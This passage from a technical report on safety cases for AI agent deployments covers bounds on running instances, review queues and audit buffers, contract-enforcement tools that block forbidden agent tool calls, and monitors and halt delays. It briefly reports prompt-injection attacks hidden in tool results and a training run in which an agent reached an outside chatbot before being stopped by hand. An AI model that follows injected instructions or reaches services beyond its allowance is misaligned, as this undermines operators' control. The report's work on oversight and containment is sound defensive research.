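| Research by three agents in sequence | 50 topics | The allocated budgets never exceeded the total |
| Logic puzzles under three kinds of contract | 50 puzzles | Success rose from 70% under the tightest limits to 86% under the loosest |
| Writing messages in a crisis | 24 scenarios | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant change in quality |

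In the coding experiment, the agents with contracts were limited to three attempts and the others to six, so the token limit alone doesn't explain the saving. The fall in success was not statistically significant, but with 70 problems it could still be real.

The research experiment is more relevant to resource bounds. Although the shares added up correctly, one agent used 56,000 tokens of a budget of 40,000 before the system stopped it, because the number of tokens in a call is known only after the call ends. A bound like A1 would have failed before the system stopped the agent. Instances are easier to control because a platform can count them before it starts another. An operator could divide 8 places among agents that start helpers, and the platform could refuse any start that exceeded an agent's share. Ye and Tan do not include instances among their resources.

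ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, checks each call an agent makes to a tool, such as a refund service. Engineers write the contracts in a logic for specifying the order of events, and the system turns each contract into a small automaton that tracks the agent's calls and blocks any that break the contract. One example contract forbids any refund before an approval and any refund above $42, similar to the operator's rule on reviews.

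On 280 customer-service tasks, ContrAgent raised the rate at which forbidden requests were correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted tasks went from 91% to 90%. Putting the rules in the agent's instructions instead blocked 94% of forbidden requests but cut completion to 64%. In a replay of recorded attacks that hid instructions in tool results to target GPT-4o, the attackers' success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across 22 models, most of the attacks ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, so it had no call to block.

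The other two tests used finished recordings. ContrAgent identified unsafe behaviour in 571 records with an F1 score of 91.8% (F1 combines precision and recall). In recordings of customer-service agents, Claude 3.7 completed 25–60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the type of service, but never completed a task four times without breaking a rule. Much of this is due to one rule, which forbids combining a message to the user with a tool call. Claude 3.7 broke that rule in 97–99% of its successful runs.

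ContrAgent also blocks an event that permanently violates an assumption. This is a sensible policy for the operator. When a ninth instance starts, the gateway should stop releasing high-impact actions until somebody has dealt with it.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an agent to supply a mathematical proof with each tool call, showing that the call keeps the agreed conditions whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. In their main example, an agent booking a trip must spend at most €2,000, choose hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send a passport only to the consulate. They prove in the proof assistant Lean that the conditions hold even if the agent is hostile. They leave open how much effort it takes to find the proofs in practice.

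None of the three works gives a contract for the number of running instances, the length of a queue or the contents of a buffer:

| Work | What its contracts limit | How close it comes to A1 to A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and Tan | Tokens, calls, iterations, time and cost | Sharing out a total would also work for instances |
| Xiao and colleagues | The order of actions, numbers of calls, values such as a refund amount, and tokens | A cap on calls that start helpers would limit starts in one session, not how many agents run at once |
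| Ciliberto and colleagues | Money, disclosure of documents and choice of hotel, in the main example | The method accepts any precise condition, but the paper develops it for one agent under one contract |

The operator could use any of these systems to enforce rules on what an agent does, but would still need separate support for all three bounds.

### From the records to the running system

Even when a contract is perfectly enforced, it applies only to a system's records, and these may not match what is happening. Ciliberto and colleagues analyze this gap between a specification and the world using two conditions. Fidelity requires the records to remain a valid description of the world. Adequacy requires that whenever the records satisfy the contract, the world they describe is safe.

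A ninth instance sharing a row of the approval table is a failure of fidelity. The row records an approval and the gateway checks it correctly, but nobody has approved what the ninth instance is about to do. The operator's rule also has an adequacy problem. It requires a recorded review before each high-impact action, and a rejection is a review, so a gateway could follow the rule and still pay an invoice that the reviewer had rejected. The operator should change the rule to require a recorded approval, and then prove the new rule.

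For A1, fidelity means that the platform's count is never lower than the number of agents running. Ciliberto and colleagues' payment module suggests a way to achieve this. It adds each payment instruction to a protected register before sending it, and keeps the entry even if the request times out, because the payment may still go through. The platform could likewise record each agent before starting it, and delete the entry only after confirming that the process has ended. If the platform lost contact with a machine, the agents on it would stay in the count. The register might then show 8 agents when only 6 were running, so the platform would sometimes refuse to start an agent unnecessarily, but it would not allow a ninth to run.

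This works only if no agent can start a process without the platform or edit the register. Ciliberto and colleagues call the corresponding condition isolation, which means that an agent can affect the protected system only through requests that the Airlock executes. With isolation, the argument applies to any agent, so the operator can replace the language model without repeating the argument. Isolation doesn't protect the register from an administrator or from a fault in the hosting company's software.

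Some assumptions will therefore remain, and Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording each one in an assurance case, along with how the parties intend to handle it. The parties can prove it from more basic conditions, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, accept the risk, or combine these options. For example, the head of security could be responsible for the operator's assumption that agents cannot change their quotas, and an alarm could also sound on every quota change.

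Before signing, the parties should also record the evidence for each remaining assumption and what will happen if that assumption fails. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that a supplier's agreement to take responsibility for a failure does not replace evidence that its service stays within its limits. For example, the hosting company's promise to pay for any damage that a ninth instance causes gives the operator no more reason to believe A1.

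## Calculating whether a queue or buffer can overflow

In its contract, the review team promises that at most 64 requests will be waiting at any time, provided that A1 holds. The team can support this promise by calculating the largest backlog that can build up when requests arrive faster than the reviewer handles them. If the calculation shows that the queue never has to refuse a request, the proof doesn't need to cover refusals.

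### The largest possible backlog

Network calculus is a method for finding the most work that can pile up in a queue. *A calculus for network delay. I. Network elements in isolation* (Cruz, 1991) developed it for computer networks. The method assumes that a source sends at most b + rt requests in any period of t seconds, where b is the burst and r is the rate, and it uses no probabilities. In the worked example, each instance has a burst of 4 requests and a rate of 0.1 requests per second.

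*On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (Jiang, 2026) restates Cruz's result that the bursts and rates of separate sources add up. Eight instances together therefore have a burst of 32 requests and a rate of 0.8 requests per second. The reviewer may take up to 20 seconds to start, then removes at least one request per second from the queue until it is empty.

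Suppose the queue has been non-empty for u seconds. At most 32 + 0.8u requests have arrived. During the first 20 seconds the reviewer may have taken none, so the backlog can grow to 32 + 0.8 × 20 = 48. After that the reviewer has taken at least u − 20 requests, so the backlog is at most 52 − 0.2u, which falls as u increases. The largest possible backlog is therefore 48, within the limit of 64.

Le Boudec and Thiran's *Network Calculus* gives the general formula, b + rT, where T is the longest delay before service starts. The formula applies only if the arrival rate r is no greater than the service rate. The book also proves that the bound is tight, meaning that some permitted traffic reaches it. Here, the queue reaches the bound if all eight instances send their bursts just as the reviewer pauses and then keep sending at the full rate.

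With ten instances, the bound is 40 + 1.0 × 20 = 60 requests. Requests can then arrive as fast as the reviewer takes them, so a backlog of 60 may never shrink. With eleven instances, requests can arrive at 1.1 per second. The backlog can reach 66 by the time the reviewer starts, then grow by six requests a minute for as long as the traffic continues, so it has no finite bound.

### Showing that A2 depends on A1

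The number of instances determines the burst and the rate, so the calculation supports A2 only if the operator can support a limit on instances. The safety case should show this link. In GSN, the operator can place a strategy called "Argument by network calculus" beneath A2, with separate goals for the number of instances, the burst and rate of each, and the reviewer's speed and delay. Another goal states that these figures give a backlog of at most 48, with the calculation as its solution. In CAE, the same claims support a calculation step.

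The calculation doesn't need a limit as low as 8 instances. If the operator supports A2 with the weaker claim that at most 10 instances ever run, a ninth instance during an upgrade violates A1, but A2 is still supported. The operator still cannot rely on the proof during the upgrade, but nobody has to redo the argument about the queue.

The 20 seconds must cover the total length of the reviewer's pauses while requests are waiting. Two pauses of 20 seconds raise the bound for eight instances to 32 + 0.8 × 40 = 64, which fills the queue exactly, and the bound for nine instances to 72. If the reviewer sometimes restarts during a busy period, the operator should therefore add up the pauses before using the formula.

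The burst and rate are also assumptions until somebody enforces them. Zhang (1995) describes guaranteed network performance as a contract under which the guarantee holds only if the client sends no more than it declared. The operator can enforce the declared figures with a token bucket. Each instance starts with 4 tokens, the maximum, and gains one every 10 seconds when below that. It spends one token per request and has to wait if it has none.

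This limiter should be at the entrance to the queue, because a delay between the two can make traffic burstier. A delay of up to Δ seconds can increase the burst from b to b + rΔ, according to a result that Jiang also restates. A gateway that held requests for up to 10 seconds would raise the combined burst of eight instances from 32 to 40, and the largest backlog from 48 to 56.

### A queue with random arrivals

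The M/M/1/K model treats arrival times and review durations as random. KTH's *EP2200 Queueing theory and teletraffic systems* lists its assumptions as Poisson arrivals, exponential service times, one server and a finite capacity. Poisson arrivals come independently of each other at a constant average rate. With exponential service times, most reviews are short but a few take much longer. Debian's *qsmm1k.m*, a file of queueing formulas, defines K as the largest number of requests in the system, including the one under review.

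The load ρ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. The probability that a new request finds the system full is:

(1 − ρ)ρᴷ / (1 − ρᴷ⁺¹)

At a load of exactly 1, this becomes 1/(K + 1). With 64 places in all and every instance sending 0.1 requests per second on average, the two methods give:

| Instances | Largest backlog in network calculus | Requests refused in M/M/1/K | Average time between refusals |
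|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 1.3 in 10 million | 115 days |
| 9 | 54 | 1 in 8,500 | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 60 | 1 in 65 | 65 seconds |
| 11 | No finite bound | 1 in 11 | 10 seconds |

A2 allows 64 requests to wait in addition to the one under review, so K could be 65. That would lengthen the 115 days to 144 and change 1 in 65 to 1 in 66. Using 64 is slightly more cautious.

The random model never gives a probability of zero. Even with eight instances it predicts about three refusals a year, so it can't support a claim that the queue never needs to refuse a request. It does show that the margin disappears quickly, because two extra instances raise the load by a quarter and make refusals about 120,000 times as likely.

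### Why the methods disagree at ten instances

With ten instances, network calculus shows that the queue never fills, while the random model predicts a refusal about once a minute. Both calculations are correct, but they use different assumptions about arrivals and reviews.

In network calculus, 1.0 request per second is a limit on the long-run rate. Ten instances can send at most 40 + 3,600 = 3,640 requests in an hour. In the random model, 1.0 request per second is an average, so the hourly total varies around 3,600 and exceeds 3,640 in about a quarter of all hours. The random model also allows a run of slow reviews, whereas the reviewer in network calculus never falls below one request per second after its initial delay. At a load of 1, the reviewer has no spare capacity to clear the backlog these variations cause, so the queue sometimes fills.

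The random model is not always more cautious than network calculus, because it leaves out the reviewer's 20-second pause and the possibility that every instance sends a burst at once. Network calculus includes both. To support the claim that the queue never fills, the operator should use network calculus and enforce the limits it assumes. The random model is better for roughly estimating how often agents will meet a full queue if nobody enforces those limits.

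### How long the audit buffer lasts

The same reasoning applies to A3. If the log store stops, eight instances writing 400 records per second fill the buffer in 25 seconds, and ten instances fill it in 20. An operator who knows only that the log store restarts within 22 seconds can therefore support A3 for eight instances but not for ten.

The log store must also remove records at least as fast as the instances write them, or the buffer will eventually fill even without a stoppage. Suppose it can remove 500 per second. After a 20-second stop with eight instances, the buffer holds 8,000 records, and that number falls by only 100 per second. A second 20-second stop adds another 8,000, so the buffer overflows unless at least 60 seconds have passed since the first stop ended. The logging team needs to know the slowest removal rate, the longest stop and the shortest time between stops.

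The figure of 50 records per second has no burst allowance, so A3 also needs evidence that an instance never writes faster, not just that it averages 50. If the fault that stops the log store also makes agents record errors at twice the usual rate, eight instances fill the buffer in 12.5 seconds.

### Arrivals in measured traffic

Several recent studies measured requests to language models, though none measured requests for review. They can show which assumptions about arrivals are risky, but the operator has to measure the actual burst and rate.

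*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. It measured burstiness with the coefficient of variation of the times between requests, which is 1 for Poisson arrivals and higher for burstier traffic. Over short periods, this coefficient was often above 1, and no single distribution fitted every model best. One large model had bursty traffic for two days and steady traffic later the same week, so an operator who measured only one steady day could underestimate how bursty the traffic gets.

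Traffic to the two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, was close to Poisson, probably because the requests came from a wider range of clients. For one ordinary model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and changes in the largest clients' activity explained much of the burstiness. Poisson arrivals are a good approximation when many independent sources each contribute a little. The operator has only eight sources, so one busy instance can change the whole pattern.

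*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests over four months on a global marketplace for AI models. Depending on the type of model and the hour, the busiest 5% of seconds carried from about 9.5% to 18% of an hour's requests. That concentration alone doesn't rule out Poisson arrivals for a small stream. At 0.8 requests per second, a Poisson stream would have about 20% of its requests in the busiest 5% of seconds, because most seconds contain one request or none. The study also found that arrival patterns shift over days and months, which is a stronger objection to a Poisson model with a constant average rate.

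*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each user request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The agents made 1.2 tool calls per step on average, and 4 at the 99th percentile. If every tool call needed a review, allowing for bursts of 4 would be enough for about 99% of steps. But the study includes some 357,000 steps, so up to about 3,500 of them could have exceeded 4 calls. A burst of 4 is therefore not a safe worst-case bound unless a limiter holds back the excess calls.

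Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, followed 11.7 million requests over two weeks on a platform for general-purpose agents. Automated triggers started 35.8% of tasks. When an agent worked through tool calls by itself, half of its model requests started within 8.3 seconds of the previous one. If each model request led to a review, an agent could exceed 0.1 review requests per second for long stretches. The operator's rate is plausible only because most actions need no review.

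### What can defeat the calculation

Retries can invalidate both methods. In M/M/1/K, a refused customer "goes away forever" (Real Statistics, *M/M/1/K Queueing Model*), but an agent may try again, or resend a request that is still waiting. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed two production traces from coding agents, notes that an agent treats a response that takes too long as a failure. With eight instances and a first-come, first-served queue, a request can wait up to 20 + 32 = 52 seconds. If agents resend after 30 seconds, the arrival rate could double to 1.6 per second, for which no finite bound exists. The operator can make every retry use a token, or have the queue discard duplicates.

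Correlated bursts mainly affect the random model, because network calculus already allows for all instances sending their bursts together. Zheng and colleagues found that automated tasks often recur at short intervals, with a median of 30 minutes or less in groups that contained 88.3% of recurring tasks. If a timer starts work on all eight instances at once, their requests are not independent, and the estimate of one refusal every 115 days no longer applies.

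Agents that start other agents can add to the burst and the rate. If each of the eight instances starts one helper with its own allowance, the combined burst is 64 and the rate is 1.6 per second. This would also break A1, which counts helpers. Wang and colleagues report that agents in their traces start subagents. In Zheng and colleagues' measurements, however, only 0.225% of pairs of requests that branched from the same earlier request overlapped in time. This is only weak evidence for A1, because a helper that is waiting for a tool makes no model request but still counts as an instance.

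The calculation can fail even if A1 holds. Suppose the platform replaces each instance when its task ends, and every new instance starts with 4 tokens. If instances last 20 seconds, each can send 6 requests in its lifetime, so eight running at once can send 48 every 20 seconds, or 2.4 per second. Instances would have to last at least 160 seconds on average to keep the rate at or below 1 per second. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median user-started task lasted 21 seconds. The operator should therefore attach the tokens to the eight places, so that a new instance starts with only the tokens its predecessor left.

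A change of model may also slow reviews. Eight instances send up to 0.8 requests per second, so the reviewer must spend no more than 1.25 seconds on each request. In the reasoning-model traffic that Xiang and colleagues studied, the reasoning could be four times as long as the answer on average. If switching to a reasoning model made each review take five times as long, the reviewer would handle one request every 5 seconds and could keep up with only two instances. The review team should therefore treat any change to the reviewer's model as a defeater of A2 until a load test confirms the new rate.

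## Testing and monitoring resource bounds in a running system

The queue calculation is only as accurate as its figures for the number of instances, the size of their bursts and the length of the reviewer's pauses. Engineers can check those figures by testing the system and measuring it in use.

### Four kinds of evidence for A1

The weakest evidence for A1 is a document that states the limit. A deployment plan that specifies eight agents shows what its author intended, but the plan would be the same if twelve were running.

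An inspected setting is somewhat better, but what it shows depends on the platform. In Kubernetes, a Deployment runs several copies of a program, each in its own pod, and its `replicas` field gives the desired number of copies. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, a controller changes the actual state to the desired state at a controlled rate. `replicas: 8` is therefore a target, and the actual number can be above or below it. An autoscaler's maximum likewise limits the target that the autoscaler can set, not how many copies run while the platform moves towards that target.

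A test that tries to start a ninth instance is stronger because it shows what the platform does. The team should try every route it knows: raising the target, triggering the autoscaler, updating the software under load, and having an agent start a helper. It should also cut off a machine that is running agents, to see whether the platform starts replacements while the original agents are still working. The result covers only the routes and conditions the team tried.

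The strongest evidence is a mechanism that rejects the ninth instance at admission, before it starts. A Kubernetes resource quota does this, so within its namespace it also rejects attempts that nobody thought to test. The operator still needs to test that the quota is in force, because an administrator may have put it in the wrong namespace.

### How an update turns 8 copies into 10 or more

The engineer who raised D1 was worried that a software update could start extra instances. Kubernetes does this by default in a rolling update, when it gradually replaces old copies and may create up to 25% more than the desired number. *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, from the Kubernetes documentation, explains that Kubernetes rounds this allowance up. With eight desired copies, the allowance is two, so ten can run.

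The ten copies do not include those that are shutting down. After Kubernetes signals a pod to stop, it gives the pod some time to finish but no longer counts it as one of the Deployment's copies. Kubernetes' *KEP-5882*, a design proposal for changing this, notes that such pods can still do useful work or hold old connections. An agent that is finishing a task can still send actions to the gateway, so it counts under A1. If every old copy takes longer to stop than the rest of the update takes, all eight old and all eight new copies run at once.

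The proposal also describes how other arrangements behave. With eight desired copies and one agent process per pod, the largest numbers are:

| Arrangement | Most copies running during one update |
|---|---|
| Rolling update, default settings | 10, or up to 16 with copies that are shutting down |
| Rolling update with no extra copies allowed | 8, or up to 16 with copies that are shutting down |
| "Recreate" strategy, which ends all old copies first | 8, but raising the target can start new copies while old ones are still shutting down |
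| An early-stage option that waits for old copies to end, with no extra copies allowed | 8 |
| Quota of 8 pods | 8 in that namespace |

Setting the extra allowance to zero isn't enough, because a rolling update starts replacements without waiting for the old copies to end. Running fewer copies isn't enough either. With a target of six, the allowance of 1.5 rounds up to two and the update would peak at eight copies, but slow shutdowns can still bring the total to twelve.

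A quota handles this better. Red Hat, whose OpenShift platform is built on Kubernetes, defines the pod quota as a cap on all pods in a non-terminal state, which includes pods that are still shutting down. During an update, the quota blocks new copies until old ones have ended. However, the Kubernetes proposal cites a case in which pods blocked by a quota had to retry at ever longer intervals, which can slow an update considerably. The operator may have to accept slower updates to keep A1 true.

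The team should count processes on the machines or connections at the gateway, rather than rely on the status of a Deployment. That status leaves out copies that are shutting down, so it could show eight throughout an update in which sixteen agents were running.

### Overfilling the review queue

Two load tests are useful for A2. One checks the calculation by having all eight instances send their bursts together while the reviewer pauses for 20 seconds. The queue should never hold more than 48 requests. If it reaches 55, A2 still holds, but at least one figure in the calculation is wrong.

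The other test makes the queue overflow. Agents that keep to their declared limits can't do this during a 20-second pause, because eight of them need just over 41 seconds to send 65 requests. The team can stop the reviewer for a minute, using dummy invoices so that no real money moves, and then check four things:

- The queue refuses the 65th request, or the 55th if the team has reserved ten places for returned requests.
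- The agent whose request the queue refused takes no action, and the gateway has still not released the action several minutes later. A timeout like the one missing from the small model would release it after 5 seconds.
- Refused agents do not retry faster than their allowance of 0.1 requests per second.
- When the reviewer restarts while holding ten undecided requests, the queue takes them back without exceeding 64.

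The last check is the outstanding test for D2. The second check catches a fault that a test of the queue alone would miss, where the queue correctly refuses a request but the gateway still allows the action.

### Stopping the log store

To test A3, the team can stop the log store for 20 seconds, which should leave 8,000 records in the buffer, then restart it and time how long the buffer takes to empty. This gives the rate at which the store removes records, which nobody had measured. If the buffer empties in 80 seconds while the agents keep writing, the store is removing 500 records a second, made up of 400 new ones and 100 from the backlog. A3 depends on the slowest rate, so the team should repeat the test when the store is busiest.

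A 30-second stop tests the overflow policy. At the usual rate the agents would write 12,000 records, 2,000 more than the buffer can hold, so the writers should have to wait. Each instance can number its records so that a gap in the numbers in the permanent log reveals a loss. The team should also approve a high-impact action during the stop. The approval is stuck in the buffer, so the gateway should hold the action until the approval reaches the log. A gateway that acts directly on the reviewer's decision would release the action too early.

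### A study of 8,782 injected faults

Besides overloading a system, engineers can test it by fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce an error and observe what follows. In *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?*, Barletta, Cinque and colleagues (2024) injected errors into the Kubernetes data store, which holds both the desired and the current state of the cluster. They targeted the data store because every other component acts on what it reads there.

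Their test cluster had one control machine and four worker machines. In each experiment they put a single error into the data on its way to the store. They flipped one bit, replaced a value with a wrong one, or dropped a message. Meanwhile the cluster was starting new services, adding copies to existing ones, or moving copies off a failed machine. For comparison, they ran each of these three workloads 100 times without any error. They classified each experiment by its most severe effect:

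| Effect on the cluster | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,960 | 67.8% |
| Slower than usual | 109 | 1.2% |
| Fewer copies or resources than planned | 821 | 9.4% |
| More copies or resources than planned | 1,295 | 14.8% |
| Copies running but wrongly connected | 315 | 3.6% |
| Cluster unable to respond to changes | 245 | 2.8% |
| Widespread outage | 37 | 0.4% |

The 14.8% figure is the closest to A1, but it leaves out some of the worst cases, because uncontrolled creation of pods falls under the two most severe categories. In one such case, a single wrong bit in a label made Kubernetes lose track of which pods belonged to a service, so it kept creating new ones until they filled the cluster. In more than 85% of the experiments, the user received no error message.

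Flipped bits and wrong values led to extra copies or resources in 15–16% of experiments, but dropped messages did so in only 8 of 505. Before the main study, Barletta and colleagues had tried existing tools that inject simpler faults, such as crashes and delays, and the cluster always recovered. An operator who tests A1 only by crashing machines could therefore see the platform pass every test, even if it starts extra agents when one stored number is wrong.

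The researchers caused every error and did not measure how often such errors occur in practice, so none of these percentages is the probability that A1 will fail. Their category also includes experiments in which Kubernetes created more pods in total than usual, even if some replaced others and the number running at once never rose. The cluster used a default configuration, so the study doesn't show whether a quota would have blocked the extra copies. The operator can still try the same errors on a platform that has a quota.

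### What zero failures show

Suppose the team performs 300 updates with the repaired updater and never counts a ninth process. If every update has the same probability p of starting one, and the updates are independent, the probability of 300 clean updates is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 0.01 this is about 5%. A higher p would make a clean record less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

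The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. When n is large, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. For small n, the rule slightly overstates the limit. After ten clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. The probability that p is below 3/n also depends on what the team had reason to believe about p before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

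Three hundred clean updates only bring the upper limit on the breach rate per update down to 1%, which is not low. If the true rate were that high and the operator updated the agents every week, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 41%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean updates.

A similar rule applies to time in service if breaches occur independently at a constant rate. After 90 days without a ninth instance, the 95% upper limit on the breach rate is 3 in 90 days, or one a month, so the record doesn't show that a ninth instance can't start.

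Trials are often not independent. If the fault appears only when the machines are busy, running all 300 updates on one quiet Sunday provides almost no evidence about a Monday. If the team instead runs 30 updates on each of ten days, and conditions on the day determine whether the fault appears, the 300 updates count as only about ten trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. If the outcome depends only on the configuration, one update is as informative as 300, and the team learns more by changing the load, the order of events or the speed of shutdown than by repeating the same test.

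The count must also restart after any change that could affect the result, such as a new version of the updater. If the team finds a ninth process and fixes the cause, it can't include the earlier clean updates in n, because they tested different software.

The upper limit on the failure rate never reaches zero, however many trials succeed, but the theorem requires A1 to be true at every moment. In the safety case, 300 updates without a failure support the claim "An update starts a ninth instance less than 1% of the time". To support A1 as written, the operator also needs an argument about the mechanism that blocks a ninth instance.

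### Peaks between measurements

Monitoring continues the test while the system is in use, but a monitor that takes readings at intervals can miss a short peak. If an update causes old and new agents to overlap for five seconds, a monitor that counts processes once a minute has a 1 in 12 chance of detecting the overlap. Over twelve such updates, the chance of missing every overlap is about 35%. Barletta and colleagues took readings every 3 seconds, which would still miss two thirds of one-second breaches.

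A high-water mark lets the monitor take a reading once an hour without missing a peak in between. The component that starts and stops agents, or adds and removes requests, updates its count at every change and stores the highest value so far. It should also save the time of the peak, so that engineers can find the cause, and keep the value somewhere that survives a restart, because a crash caused by overload would otherwise erase the evidence.

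If a queue refuses requests when full, its high-water mark stops at the limit of 64 whether the queue filled briefly without refusing any requests or refused hundreds. The operator therefore also needs a count of refusals. For the audit buffer, the operator needs a count of how often a writer had to wait.

A low mark is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the queue has never held more than 20 requests in a year, the eight instances may never have all sent their bursts at the same time, a situation that the overflow test and the calculation do cover.

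### Detecting a breach and preventing one

An alert is more useful if it sounds before the bound fails. For the review queue, 48 is a natural threshold because it is the calculated maximum backlog. If a 49th request is waiting, one of the calculation's assumptions is false, but A2 still holds. There may be little time to act. If the reviewer has stopped and eight instances keep sending a total of 0.8 requests a second, the remaining 16 places fill in 20 seconds. An alert at 5,000 records in the audit buffer leaves 12.5 seconds. In either case, a person would be too slow, so a program has to respond, for example by pausing the agents.

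For A1, if the system normally runs eight instances, an alert set below the bound of eight would sound all day, and one set at nine would sound only when the ninth instance was already running. The operator could normally run six and set the alert at seven, or rely on a mechanism that refuses to start a ninth.

Even a fast monitor only detects a breach, and stopping it takes more time. If the monitor counts processes once a minute and the operator's halt command takes another half minute to work, a ninth instance can run for 90 seconds. In that time it can send 13 review requests and, in the worked example, use another agent's approval. Any time people take to decide adds to the delay. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 35-second maximum for cutting off a research job runs from the halt order. The order can come much later than the alert. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar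 en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a training run in September 2026, before the 35-second cutoff system was announced, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. But the expected automatic stop did not happen, people were unsure whether to end the run, and somebody stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

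An operator who cites monitoring for A1 should state the longest it could take to notice a ninth instance, to decide how to respond, and to stop the instance. The sum of these three times is the longest a breach can last. This limit can support an argument that a breach would do little harm, but not the claim that at most eight instances run. The team should also deliberately start a ninth instance in a test copy of the system to check whether the alarm works.

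A reviewer needs to see the monitor's failures as well as its successes. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the independent evaluator METR, they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The operator should give its reviewer the full list of breaches that the monitor missed or reported late, not just a summary.

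### Connecting measurements to claims

A measurement affects the safety case only if somebody has decided in advance which claim it bears on. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, links measurements to claims through safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a measurement, a threshold and a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been harmed.

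This differs from ordinary performance monitoring. The average waiting time is useful to the review team, but it is a poor indicator for A2, because the average can stay low on a day when the queue briefly overflows. Better indicators for the worked example would be:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: at most 8 agent processes run | High-water mark of processes connected to the gateway | 9 | The gateway stops releasing high-impact actions |
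| The backlog never exceeds 48 | High-water mark of the review queue | 49 | The review team checks the burst, the rate and the reviewer's delay |
| A2: at most 64 requests wait | The same high-water mark | 65 | The gateway stops releasing high-impact actions |
| The reviewer starts within 20 seconds | Longest pause while requests are waiting | More than 20 seconds | The review team recalculates the backlog |
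| A3: no record finds the buffer full | Number of times a writer had to wait | 1 | The gateway stops releasing high-impact actions |

The second and fourth rows concern claims that support A2. These claims can fail while A2 is still true, which gives the team a warning before the proof stops applying.

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which software uses such measurements to update the argument while the system is in use. The operator could combine this approach with the Assurance 2.0 rules on defeaters. When the count reaches nine, a program adds the defeater "Nine agent processes were running at 10:42 on Monday", which leaves A1 and the top claim unsupported. Without these updates, the safety case might continue to show A1 as true until the next annual review.

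The claim should stay open even after the count falls back to eight, because A1 applies at all times and whatever let the ninth instance start may let another start. Somebody has to find the cause, fix it and repeat the tests before closing the defeater.

Missing measurements should also reopen the claim. If the process counter crashes, its last reading of eight could stay on the screen for weeks. The operator can treat any reading more than a few minutes old as a crossed threshold. Similarly, Raj reports that the system behind OpenAI's 35-second figure denies all requests for model output if the central service fails.

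False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If the counter briefly counts a restarting agent twice, it will reopen A1 every few days even though no ninth instance has run, and engineers may start to close the defeater without investigating. It is better to correct the counter than to raise the threshold to ten, which would stop the alarms but would mean the operator was no longer measuring A1.

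## Incidents in which an assumed resource bound failed

Tests and monitors cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. The operator can find more in studies of bugs in verified software and in reports of outages, because these describe limits that other engineers misjudged or overlooked.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes whose code had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep several servers synchronized so that they look like a single server to users. Chapar is a data store designed so that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

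The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a program duplicated or reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the protocols that coordinate the servers. They found 16 elsewhere:

- Eleven concerned the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk.
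- Two were in specifications. One of them would have let IronFleet pass verification even if it carried out duplicate requests twice, though its developers did not consider this a bug.
- Three were in the tools that run the verification.

For comparison, a sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and widely used. Still, their search suggests that the proofs worked well for the parts they covered.

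Four of the shim-layer bugs involved a limit on size or memory:

| Bug | What exceeded the limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| V6 (Verdi) | A server about 200 requests behind received an update too large for its buffer | The server crashed |
| V7 (Verdi) | The update for a server about 2,500 requests behind was too large for one network packet | The lead server stopped answering users |
| V8 (Verdi) | Listing more than 500,000 missing requests used up the lead server's stack memory | The lead server crashed, and the others could follow |
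| C3 (Chapar) | A message was too large for one network packet | Part of it stayed in a buffer and could combine with later messages |

The researchers reached V8 only after applying fixes for V6 and V7. Raising one limit can let a backlog grow until it reaches another limit. For example, if the operator enlarged the review queue from 64 places to 1,000, the last request could wait 17 minutes for a reviewer who handles one request per second. An agent might give up or resend its request long before that.

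V8 occurred in code that a tool had generated from a verified function. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much stack memory it needs. The operator's model could have the same gap if it describes the order of reviews correctly but leaves out the gateway's memory.

C3 is the most worrying for a rule about records, because servers could store commands that no user had sent. In the worked example, a similar fault in the audit buffer could turn pieces of two records into an approval that nobody gave. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their proof assumes. Their theorem, like the operator's, was correct but depended on its assumptions. The developers suggested limiting the size of inputs as one remedy.

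IronFleet's developers limited the size of the data that the servers share, which let them prove that every message fits in a network packet. Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet. The proof about message sizes may explain this, but IronFleet also had the fewest unverified components.

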